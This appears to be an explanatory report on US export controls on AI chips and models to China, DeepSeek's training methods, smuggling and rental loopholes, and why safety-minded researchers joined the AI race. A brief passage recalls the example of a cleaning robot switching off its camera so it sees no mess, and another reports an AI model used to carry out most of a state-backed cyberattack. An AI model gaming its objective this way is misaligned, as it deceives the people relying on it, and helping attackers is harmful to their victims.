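By 2024 BIS was paying more attention to the chips that China might make itself. On December 2 it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Huawei's AI chips needed it, and Chinese companies could not yet make good versions in large numbers. The restriction covered every type then in production, including those made in South Korea, but it exempted memory already packaged with a processor, so the H20 was unaffected. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List and tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), the purpose was to impair China's ability to produce advanced chips for weapons, AI and other computing with military uses.

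Another gap in the controls emerged in October 2024, when analysts took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a processor made by TSMC. TSMC had apparently made it for another Chinese company, which had not revealed who it was for. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required factories to presume that any chip made with an advanced process was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. They could do so, for example, if BIS trusted the designer, or if a trusted packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, too few for a powerful AI chip.

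The most ambitious rule came in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. The AI Diffusion Rule (here "diffusion" means the spread of chips and models to other countries) divided the world into three groups. Companies in 18 allied countries could buy chips freely. China and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Everyone else, including India, Switzerland and Israel, faced limits. For most of these countries, the limit was a total TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027:

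790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 H100 chips

Individual companies could apply to exceed this limit if they met American security standards. The Biden administration wanted to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through third countries. A second aim, largely unrelated to smuggling, was to keep the largest training centres in the United States and allied countries.

The Diffusion Rule was also the first to control the weights of AI models. Exporting them would require a licence if the developer kept them private and had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. That is about 17 times the computation needed to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion words. BIS reasoned that restricting chips would achieve less if a Chinese spy or business partner could take the finished model. The rule did not cover published weights, since anyone can already download them. It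 also did not stop foreign customers from using a model that stayed on an American company's servers.

Companies were supposed to comply with the rule from May 15, 2025. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and allied governments protested. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and insulted friendly countries by treating them as second-class. But it did not replace the rule with anything comparable, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies were unsure which parts still applied. BIS did not remove the rule from the regulations until November 2026.

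### Selling to China again

Trump was initially stricter than Biden about the H20. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia by letter that the chip now needed a licence, because China might use it in a supercomputer. The letter also covered any other chip with comparable memory or communication speed, neither of which counts towards TPP.

Memory speed matters a great deal for running a model. To produce each word for a single user, a chip has to read all of the weights that the model applies from memory. Take a model with 70 billion parameters that each occupy one byte. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, and the H100 in its most common version 3,350:

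H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 words per second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 words per second

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but can answer a single user faster. The H100 is still far better for training and for serving many users at once, because it can then use each weight for several answers. Reasoning models, which produce thousands of words before they answer, had made speed for a single user much more valuable than when BIS wrote the test.

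The ban lasted three months. In July 2025, after intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration assured Nvidia that it could sell the H20 to China after all, and AMD that it could sell a similar chip (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August the government announced that it would take 15% of the revenue from these sales. The legal basis for this was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the law behind the controls forbids fees for licence applications.

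The administration also gave a new explanation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, and that H20 sales were part of a trade deal over magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. Biden's officials had also told companies they could sell weaker chips, but they had described the controls as a security measure and had not offered to loosen them in exchange for minerals or cash.

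In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), it is more than six times as powerful as the chip Washington had banned in April 2025.

BIS put this into a rule in January 2026. Its officials would now consider each application on its merits, instead of normally refusing, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. Several conditions apply:

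- The seller has to show that American customers will not go short, and can send China at most half as much of a product as it sells in the United States.
- The buyer has to have procedures for preventing military use.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips.

The testing requirement also gave the government a way to collect the money. Chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States before they go to China, and the government can charge a 25% tariff when they enter, since the Constitution allows taxes on imports.

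The official purpose was still national security, but that now meant keeping China about a generation behind and dependent on American suppliers. This policy resembled the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had abandoned in 2022, except that it also required a payment. Beijing was unwilling to depend on those suppliers and blocked the imports.

### A licence to use a model

In June 2026, after two years of debate mostly about model weights, the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves. It told Anthropic by letter that the company needed licences to provide its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person. This included foreigners living in the United States, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned off both models for everyone.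 Companies and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning.

The reason was apparently cybersecurity. Anthropic had reported that an earlier Mythos model found critical weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Seven months before the letter, the company had also disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used one of Anthropic's older models to attack about 30 organisations, with the model carrying out most of the work.

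The letter was much broader than the chip rules in two respects. BIS had expressly exempted foreigners in the United States from the main chip controls in 2022, and it had never treated Britain or Japan like China. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had also maintained for years that letting a foreigner use software on an American server is not an export, as long as they cannot download the program. Anthropic's customers sent questions to the models and received answers, but never had the weights.

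The department soon authorised Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners, according to a notice from the law firm Mayer Brown that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. In November Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, for general use, with safeguards against hacking. It offered Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that applied for it.

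Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the country that makes the best models can withdraw access to them within days, even from its allies. They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. These models also limit what such a licence requirement can achieve, because a foreign hacker who loses access to Anthropic's models can still use a weaker open-weight model. In July 2026 British and American government testers ran Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 against a simulated company network, and it completed the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models succeeded six or seven times in ten.

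### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia chips may still be able to rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power this way was not an export. Companies such as Megaspeed, based in Singapore, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres in Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

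BIS restricted this trade in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. People often describe the rule as treating remote access as an export, but it is narrower than that. What needs a licence is the supply of the chips, if the supplier knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Significant means a combined TPP of more than 12 million:

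12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100 chips

That many chips would take about seven and a half months to perform the 6 × 10²⁴ operations needed to train the 100-billion-parameter model. So a developer could still train a respectable model within the limit, but not one near the frontier.

The rule also requires a data centre's owner or operator to get a licence if the data centre starts renting to Chinese companies after receiving its chips. Data centres already renting to them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment on the rule until January 19.

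The limit applies to a single data centre, or to several that share work over a network, so a Chinese company might stay under it by renting smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. This would help little with training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but it could work well for answering customers' questions. BIS also exempted the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and videos.

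In the same rule, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of onward shipment to China. Chips for American companies' own data centres there are exempt if the supplier reports the sales. BIS also made it harder for chip manufacturers such as TSMC to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip from a Chinese designer is restricted.

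The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the controls are meant to prevent the training or running of advanced "Super Intelligence" models (the administration's name for AI in general) that could support weapons development, espionage or disinformation. In 2022, BIS had mainly cited the Chinese military's use of computers. By 2026, it considered a model's capability reason enough to control the chips behind it, whoever the customer was. Yet Chinese companies can apply to buy H200s outright under the January rule, and BIS reviews applications for both purchases and rentals case by case. The administration now treats renting chips like buying them, but has not decided how much of either to allow.

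US government departments disagree about this. BIS normally drafts chip rules and then consults other departments, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this rule and ordered its release. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, took this as proof that "Commerce resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already complained that Commerce stood in the way of action on Megaspeed.

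### Who checks where the chips go?

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. Congress was investigating whether Megaspeed had passed restricted chips on to China, and why Jensen Huang had not disclosed his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Huang resigned as chief executive in November and returned within weeks.

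On December 3, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Chinese companies that rented chips in Malaysia were using a legal gap that BIS could close by changing the rules. Smugglers, however, already break the rules, so new ones will stop them only if someone enforces them. BIS relies heavily on sellers to do this. Nvidia has to work out who its customers are, who owns them and whether their orders make sense, even though it loses sales when it finds a problem.

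Jensen Huang wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it suspected of passing them on to China or planning to. This would not necessarily clear the company, because under the export regulations a seller "knows" that a customer will divert goods if it is aware of a high probability that this will happen. Investigators can infer that awareness from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts. In the case of Megaspeed, the warning signs Nvidia's staff saw and what they did about them therefore matter more than what the company believed.

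Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer and developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips. Senators from both parties were unconvinced, and some were as interested in the regulator as in Nvidia. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

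## What have the export controls done to Chinese developers?

Export controls have kept Chinese developers short of advanced chips, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only several months. Developers have partly made up for the shortage by using chips more efficiently, renting or smuggling them and, according to American companies, copying American models. Americans disagree about whether the controls have been worth it, and both sides cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

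### DeepSeek and the shock of January 2025

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek in 2023, made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that uses AI to trade shares. The fund bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their export to China in October 2022.

On December 26, 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a language model roughly as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, which is V3 with extra training to make it a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024, explains how DeepSeek did this. In a first experiment, R1-Zero, a program gave V3 problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct ones. The model was given no worked solutions, but during training it began to check its own steps and try other approaches. Its reasoning was hard to read and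 sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand worked examples.

The extra training was cheap, at about $295,000. According to DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1, plus another 5,000 chip-hours to prepare examples. The total assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls R1 the first fully open reasoning model to match or exceed o1 on major benchmarks. OpenAI had previewed o1 only four months earlier. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, and charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with $60 for o1. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the top free app in Apple's American store. On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by about $590 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company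 in American history. Investors had read that V3 cost $5.6 million to train and wondered whether AI companies would still need so many chips. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call". Officials who had spent more than two years restricting chip exports to China had to explain how a Chinese start-up had nearly caught up with OpenAI.

### The $5.6 million model

The famous figure comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

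| Stage of training | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training, on 14.8 trillion word fragments | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Further training for conversation and reasoning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the work took about 57 days. The number of hours is believable. V3 applies 37 billion parameters to each fragment, so by the usual rule of thumb the main training needed

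6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Spread over 2,664,000 chip-hours, the training computation comes to about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip, a rate an H800 can reach. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) makes a similar check, predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours and concludes that V3 is consistent with the known scaling laws.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers only one successful training run at an assumed rental price. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the machines. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, though outsiders cannot check these estimates.

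A fairer comparison is with the roughly $40 million that OpenAI spent on chips and energy to train GPT-4, which also covers a single run. V3 cost about a seventh as much, 21 months later. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that month in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this was roughly to be expected, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model as good as GPT-4 should have cost about an eleventh as much by the end of 2024. V3 cost somewhat more than that but was a better model. Its cost therefore fit the trend, and the surprise was that a Chinese company had achieved it.

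### Making do with the H800

DeepSeek saved computation mainly by using only part of its model at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters, most of them in small networks called experts. For each word fragment, each layer uses eight experts selected for that fragment, plus one that processes every fragment. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training takes about 250 billion operations per fragment. Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every fragment, needs 2,448 billion. Google researchers had used this "mixture of experts" design years earlier.

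DeepSeek also reduced the amount of memory V3 needs. As a model writes, it stores data about every earlier fragment of text so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. V3 compresses this data to about 70 kilobytes per fragment, compared with 516 for Llama. In a conversation of 100,000 fragments, V3's data takes up 7 of the 80 gigabytes on an H800, while Llama's would take up 52.

A third saving came from doing most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But when a large group of numbers shares one scale, a single huge number makes the small ones round to almost nothing. DeepSeek's engineers therefore divided the numbers into small blocks and gave each block its own scale. In tests, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

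These three methods save money for anyone, whatever chip they use. None of them addressed a limit created by American law, although the scarcity of chips gave DeepSeek an extra reason to use them.

The fourth method did respond to the export controls, because Nvidia had slowed the H800's connection to other chips to comply with the October 2022 rule. V3's experts are spread across many chips, and DeepSeek's engineers found that the chips would spend about as long exchanging data as calculating, so doing one after the other would waste half their time. They wrote a program, DualPipe, that processes two batches of text at once, so that data for one batch can travel while the chip calculates on the other. They also sent each fragment to no more than four servers, set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle the traffic, and avoided a common technique that splits a single multiplication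 between chips, because it needs very fast connections. V3 is good evidence that BIS was right to drop its communication test in 2023.

### DeepSeek in 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of its next generation, V4, on April 24, 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, applies 49 billion to each fragment and learned from 33 trillion fragments, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). By the same rule of thumb:

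6 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰ × 3.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is three times as much as V3 used 16 months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that growth at the frontier is fivefold a year, which implies an increase of eight or nine times over the same period. So DeepSeek fell further behind in the size of its main training run, although this comparison leaves out the later training in reasoning, which has become more important.

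Much of the engineering in V4 again aimed to reduce the number of chips needed. When processing a million fragments of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per fragment and 10% of the memory for notes on the text that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. DeepSeek's researchers judged that V4-Pro's reasoning trailed the best American models by about three to six months.

DeepSeek released the finished V4-Pro in August and V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and can interpret images, in September. DeepSeek said the newer model beat Moonshot's Kimi K3 on several tests and Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). However, a company chooses which tests to publish, and Opus is not Anthropic's strongest line of models. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster,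 Leaner* (2026) reported that an October update finished tasks faster and gave shorter answers. Both changes also save chips. In November DeepSeek began selling developers the web search, file reading and speech tools from its own app.

### Renting and smuggling

After the Megaspeed scandal broke in November 2026, Chinese companies hurried to rent more chips abroad before Washington restricted the practice, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (2026). BIS restricted it a week later. Nvidia had reportedly already told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026).

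Other Chinese companies have bought smuggled chips. Estimates of how many vary enormously:

- The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000.
- The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025.
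- Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, reportedly helped move 240,000 banned chips into China over three years, as part of more than $7.5 billion in purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*.

The last two figures come from reporting on particular deals, so they are not estimates of the whole trade. If the allegation about Megaspeed is true, one network moved about 80,000 chips a year, and the low end of the think tank's range is far too low. 240,000 chips is more than a hundred times the number that trained V3.

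Megaspeed responded that Alice Huang left in 2025 and that it is conducting an internal investigation (Associated Press, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe*, 2026). Restricted chips also reached Chinese universities on the American blacklist, according to Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026). The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, but Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this.

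Smuggling has not ended the shortage, as prices show. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $850,000) for a server with eight H200 chips, three times the price a year earlier. A Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

### Did they copy American models?

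Developers routinely distil their own models. DeepSeek used R1's answers to improve V3's reasoning, and built V4 by training one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. The dispute is about using a competitor's model without permission.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

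DeepSeek had answered the earlier accusation in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. The company wrote that it had not deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages it collected contained many of them. This is plausible, because the internet contained a lot of ChatGPT's writing by 2024, but it does not address Anthropic's later, more detailed claim.

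Even if Anthropic is right, distillation cannot explain all of V4-Pro's abilities. If each of the 150,000 exchanges contained 1,000 fragments, the total would be 150 million, less than a thousandth of 1% of the text that trained V4-Pro. That is too little to give a model its general knowledge, but it could teach particular skills, since a few thousand good examples were enough to get R1 started. Distillation is therefore most useful to a developer that already has a strong model.

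### Publishing the weights

Chinese developers responded to the controls partly by making their work easier to share. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often people "forked" language-model projects, or made their own copies to work on, on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per Chinese project and 0.012 per American project. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards making models smaller and cheaper to run.

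These results show that the changes coincided with American policy, and Jin and colleagues claim no more than that. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first controls and would have set off a rush into language models anyway. But there is good reason to expect some connection, because a company without enough chips to serve the world can still publish its weights and let foreign users run the model on their own chips.

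Researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, compared with just under 16% for American models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one user may download a model many times and another may serve millions of customers from a single copy. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies often cite Chinese models in papers, while American patents hardly ever mention them. They suspect that lawyers prefer to leave the models out.

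### Huawei's chips and Beijing's restrictions

Huawei makes China's leading alternative to Nvidia's chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The think tank CSIS reported that Taiwan's TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million processors for Huawei, and each 910C contains two.

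Huawei's factories in China still lack the best chip-printing machines, and good memory chips are scarce. Developers also have to rewrite software built for Nvidia's chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips, then gone back to Nvidia's. Developers have since had more success with Chinese chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek's V4 models on a large Huawei system, and Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips alone.

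American estimates of how far China trails in making chips differ. Tarun Chhabra, the former Biden official who now heads national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies made about a hundred times as many of them (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Together, these figures imply a 400-fold difference in computing power. The 4% forecast for Huawei that Anthropic cited five months later implies only a 25-fold difference, and the gap would be even smaller for China as a whole because Huawei is not its only chipmaker. Either way, China makes far too few chips to replace Nvidia's soon.

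Beijing has nonetheless made the shortage worse. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large imports. Together they could train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion words in about seven hours. Officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese chips for running models. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 each.

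The companies want more chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price (Reuters, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026). Nvidia warned that it might not be able to fill the orders. Chinese interest in these cards later reached nearly $70 billion, of which Nvidia could reportedly supply about 1% (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*).

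### How large is the gap?

The gap looks small if one compares models and very large if one compares chips:

| Who measured it | Date | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2026 | Scores on an index of many tests | Chinese models 7 months behind on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | V4-Pro and American models on reasoning tests | 3 to 6 months behind |
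| British and American government testers | July 2026 | Attacks on a simulated company network | Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, the best American models six or seven times |
| Epoch AI | March 2025 | Computing power of known AI supercomputers | United States 75% of the world total, China 15% |

The fivefold ratio is rough because Epoch AI's count of supercomputers covers only a minority of the world's AI chips and Chinese owners have become more secretive. The count also omits some of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

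The two kinds of gap differ mainly because a developer with fewer chips can reach the same level a little later. Suppose a Chinese developer has a fifth of its American rival's compute. Compute for frontier training grows about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI has estimated that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these have the same effect as 15 times more compute each year. If both companies keep up that pace, the Chinese one reaches its rival's present level after *t* years, where

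15^*t* = 5, so *t* = ln 5 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.6 years, or about 7 months

The close match with Epoch AI's measurement is partly luck, but the calculation shows why a large difference in chips can produce a modest delay. A developer with a hundredth of its rival's compute would be about 20 months behind. Distillation and published research shorten the delay, because a follower does not have to repeat its rival's failed experiments.

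A shortage of chips also does harm that tests of the best model do not measure. DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers for almost three weeks in February 2025 because it did not have enough server capacity. The results of the hacking test also suggest that Chinese models may be further behind on long, difficult tasks than on the standard tests for which their developers publish results.

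### Are the controls working?

Chhabra told the senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. He argued that China has plenty of electricity and engineers and seriously lags only in compute. Amodei had argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's success made controls more important. A company that learns to train models more cheaply keeps buying chips and uses the ones it has to train a better model. If DeepSeek publishes a method that makes training ten times as efficient, an American company with five times as many chips can also use it and keep its fivefold advantage. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all people would require millions of chips, too many to smuggle, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.

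Nvidia and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, fear that the controls will create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them "a failure" in May 2025, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years and that the restrictions had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Sacks warned that Huawei could use its home market to grow and then sell its technology around the world. In *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, Castellano (2026) writes that Nvidia's shipments to China have fallen 44%. His research firm's scenario has Chinese companies shipping nearly 10 million AI chips a year by 2030, though he accepts that manufacturing problems and the cost of leaving Nvidia's software could prevent this.

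These arguments lead to predictions that one can at least partly check:

| Prediction | Who makes it | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers will be short of compute | Supporters of controls | Correct, though Beijing's import limits add to the shortage |
| American models will pull further ahead as training needs more chips | Supporters | No clear sign yet |
| China will not soon replace Nvidia's chips | Supporters | Correct so far |
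| Nvidia will lose much of the Chinese market | Opponents | Correct, but Beijing is now blocking sales that Washington allows |
| Chinese chipmakers will gain customers and improve | Opponents | Correct, but they still cannot make enough |
| The world will turn to Chinese technology | Opponents | Partly true of open-weight models, but not of chips |

Supporters of the export controls have been right about chips, but there is less evidence that the controls have held back Chinese models. Their best reply is that the largest effects are still to come, because a developer that cannot expand its data centres will struggle more as training runs grow. The slower growth in DeepSeek's training runs is consistent with this. But if a particular level of ability is dangerous in itself, such as being able to break into most company networks, a US lead of several months only delays China reaching it.

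The opponents' weakest claim is that selling chips will keep China dependent. When Washington offered H200 chips, Beijing turned most of them away. Opponents can answer that Beijing would have been less suspicious without years of restrictions, and that Commerce Secretary Lutnick added to the suspicion by talking about getting Chinese developers "addicted". But the Chinese government was trying to replace foreign chips well before 2022. It would probably have supported Huawei whatever Washington did, though Chinese companies would have had less reason to buy from Huawei without the controls.

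Chhabra asked the senators where America would be in the competition without the controls, and nobody can say with much confidence. The first general controls came 54 days before ChatGPT, so Chinese companies have never competed in the chatbot era with unrestricted access to chips. They also kept the A100s they already had and could buy the H800 for another year, which makes V3 a poor test of what a strict ban would do. The $70 billion of interest in Nvidia's weaker cards suggests Chinese companies would have bought far more chips if they could, although customers often ask for more than they need when they expect to receive only part of what they request.

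Both sides' arguments also depend on the separate controls on chipmaking equipment. Chinese factories can't buy ASML's best machines, so Huawei has more willing customers than it can supply. If the factories could buy those machines, a ban on Nvidia's chips would give Huawei a large market that it could supply, and Huang's warning would be much more convincing.

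## Why did researchers who feared a race join it?

Most of these researchers joined because they expected others to build powerful AI with or without them, and thought it would be safer if careful people were among the builders. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has explained this reasoning at greater length than almost anyone else. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had reasoned in much the same way, so some of the competitors that worried Amodei existed because their founders had shared his fears.

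### From biology to chip controls

Amodei started out as a biologist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he joined AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. He adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei, one of the best-known advocates of keeping advanced chips from China, had his first job in AI at the California laboratory of Baidu, a Chinese company.

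By 2016 he was at Google, where he and five co-authors wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They asked how a machine-learning system might cause accidents, and used a cleaning robot as their example. It might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to avoid breaking things, or switch off its camera so that it saw no mess. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or behave in a factory as it had learned to behave in an office. Its owner would be too busy to check everything it did. None of these five problems concerned competition between developers.

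Amodei then moved to OpenAI, where he worked on safety and later ran research. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on human judgements. People compare two attempts at a task, a second program learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the AI is rewarded for attempts the program predicts people will like. The researchers wanted a safer way to give AI goals that are hard to write down. Five years later OpenAI used the same method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, so safety research helped create the product that started the chatbot race.

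After founding Anthropic, Amodei became more outspoken about China. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the technology's benefits with countries that supported it. At Davos in January 2026, he compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security*.

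Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked Amodei in February 2025 how this fitted with years of warnings about racing. He answered that he was still worried about a race, and that the worst case was for the two countries to be level, because neither could then slow down without falling behind. Going faster to stay ahead leaves a country less time to be careful, but holding its rival back does not. Amodei said that with a two-year lead the United States might spend six months making its own AI safe, but admitted that the plan "may be futile".

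### Three premises

The case for joining, as Amodei and others make it, has three premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. It matters who builds it.
3. Our taking part improves the outcome more than it speeds up the race.

If all three are true, a researcher who fears AI should help build it, but that conclusion does not follow if any is false.

### Would someone build it anyway?

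In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei writes, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He adds that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He thinks the recipe for AI is so simple that the technology was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor.

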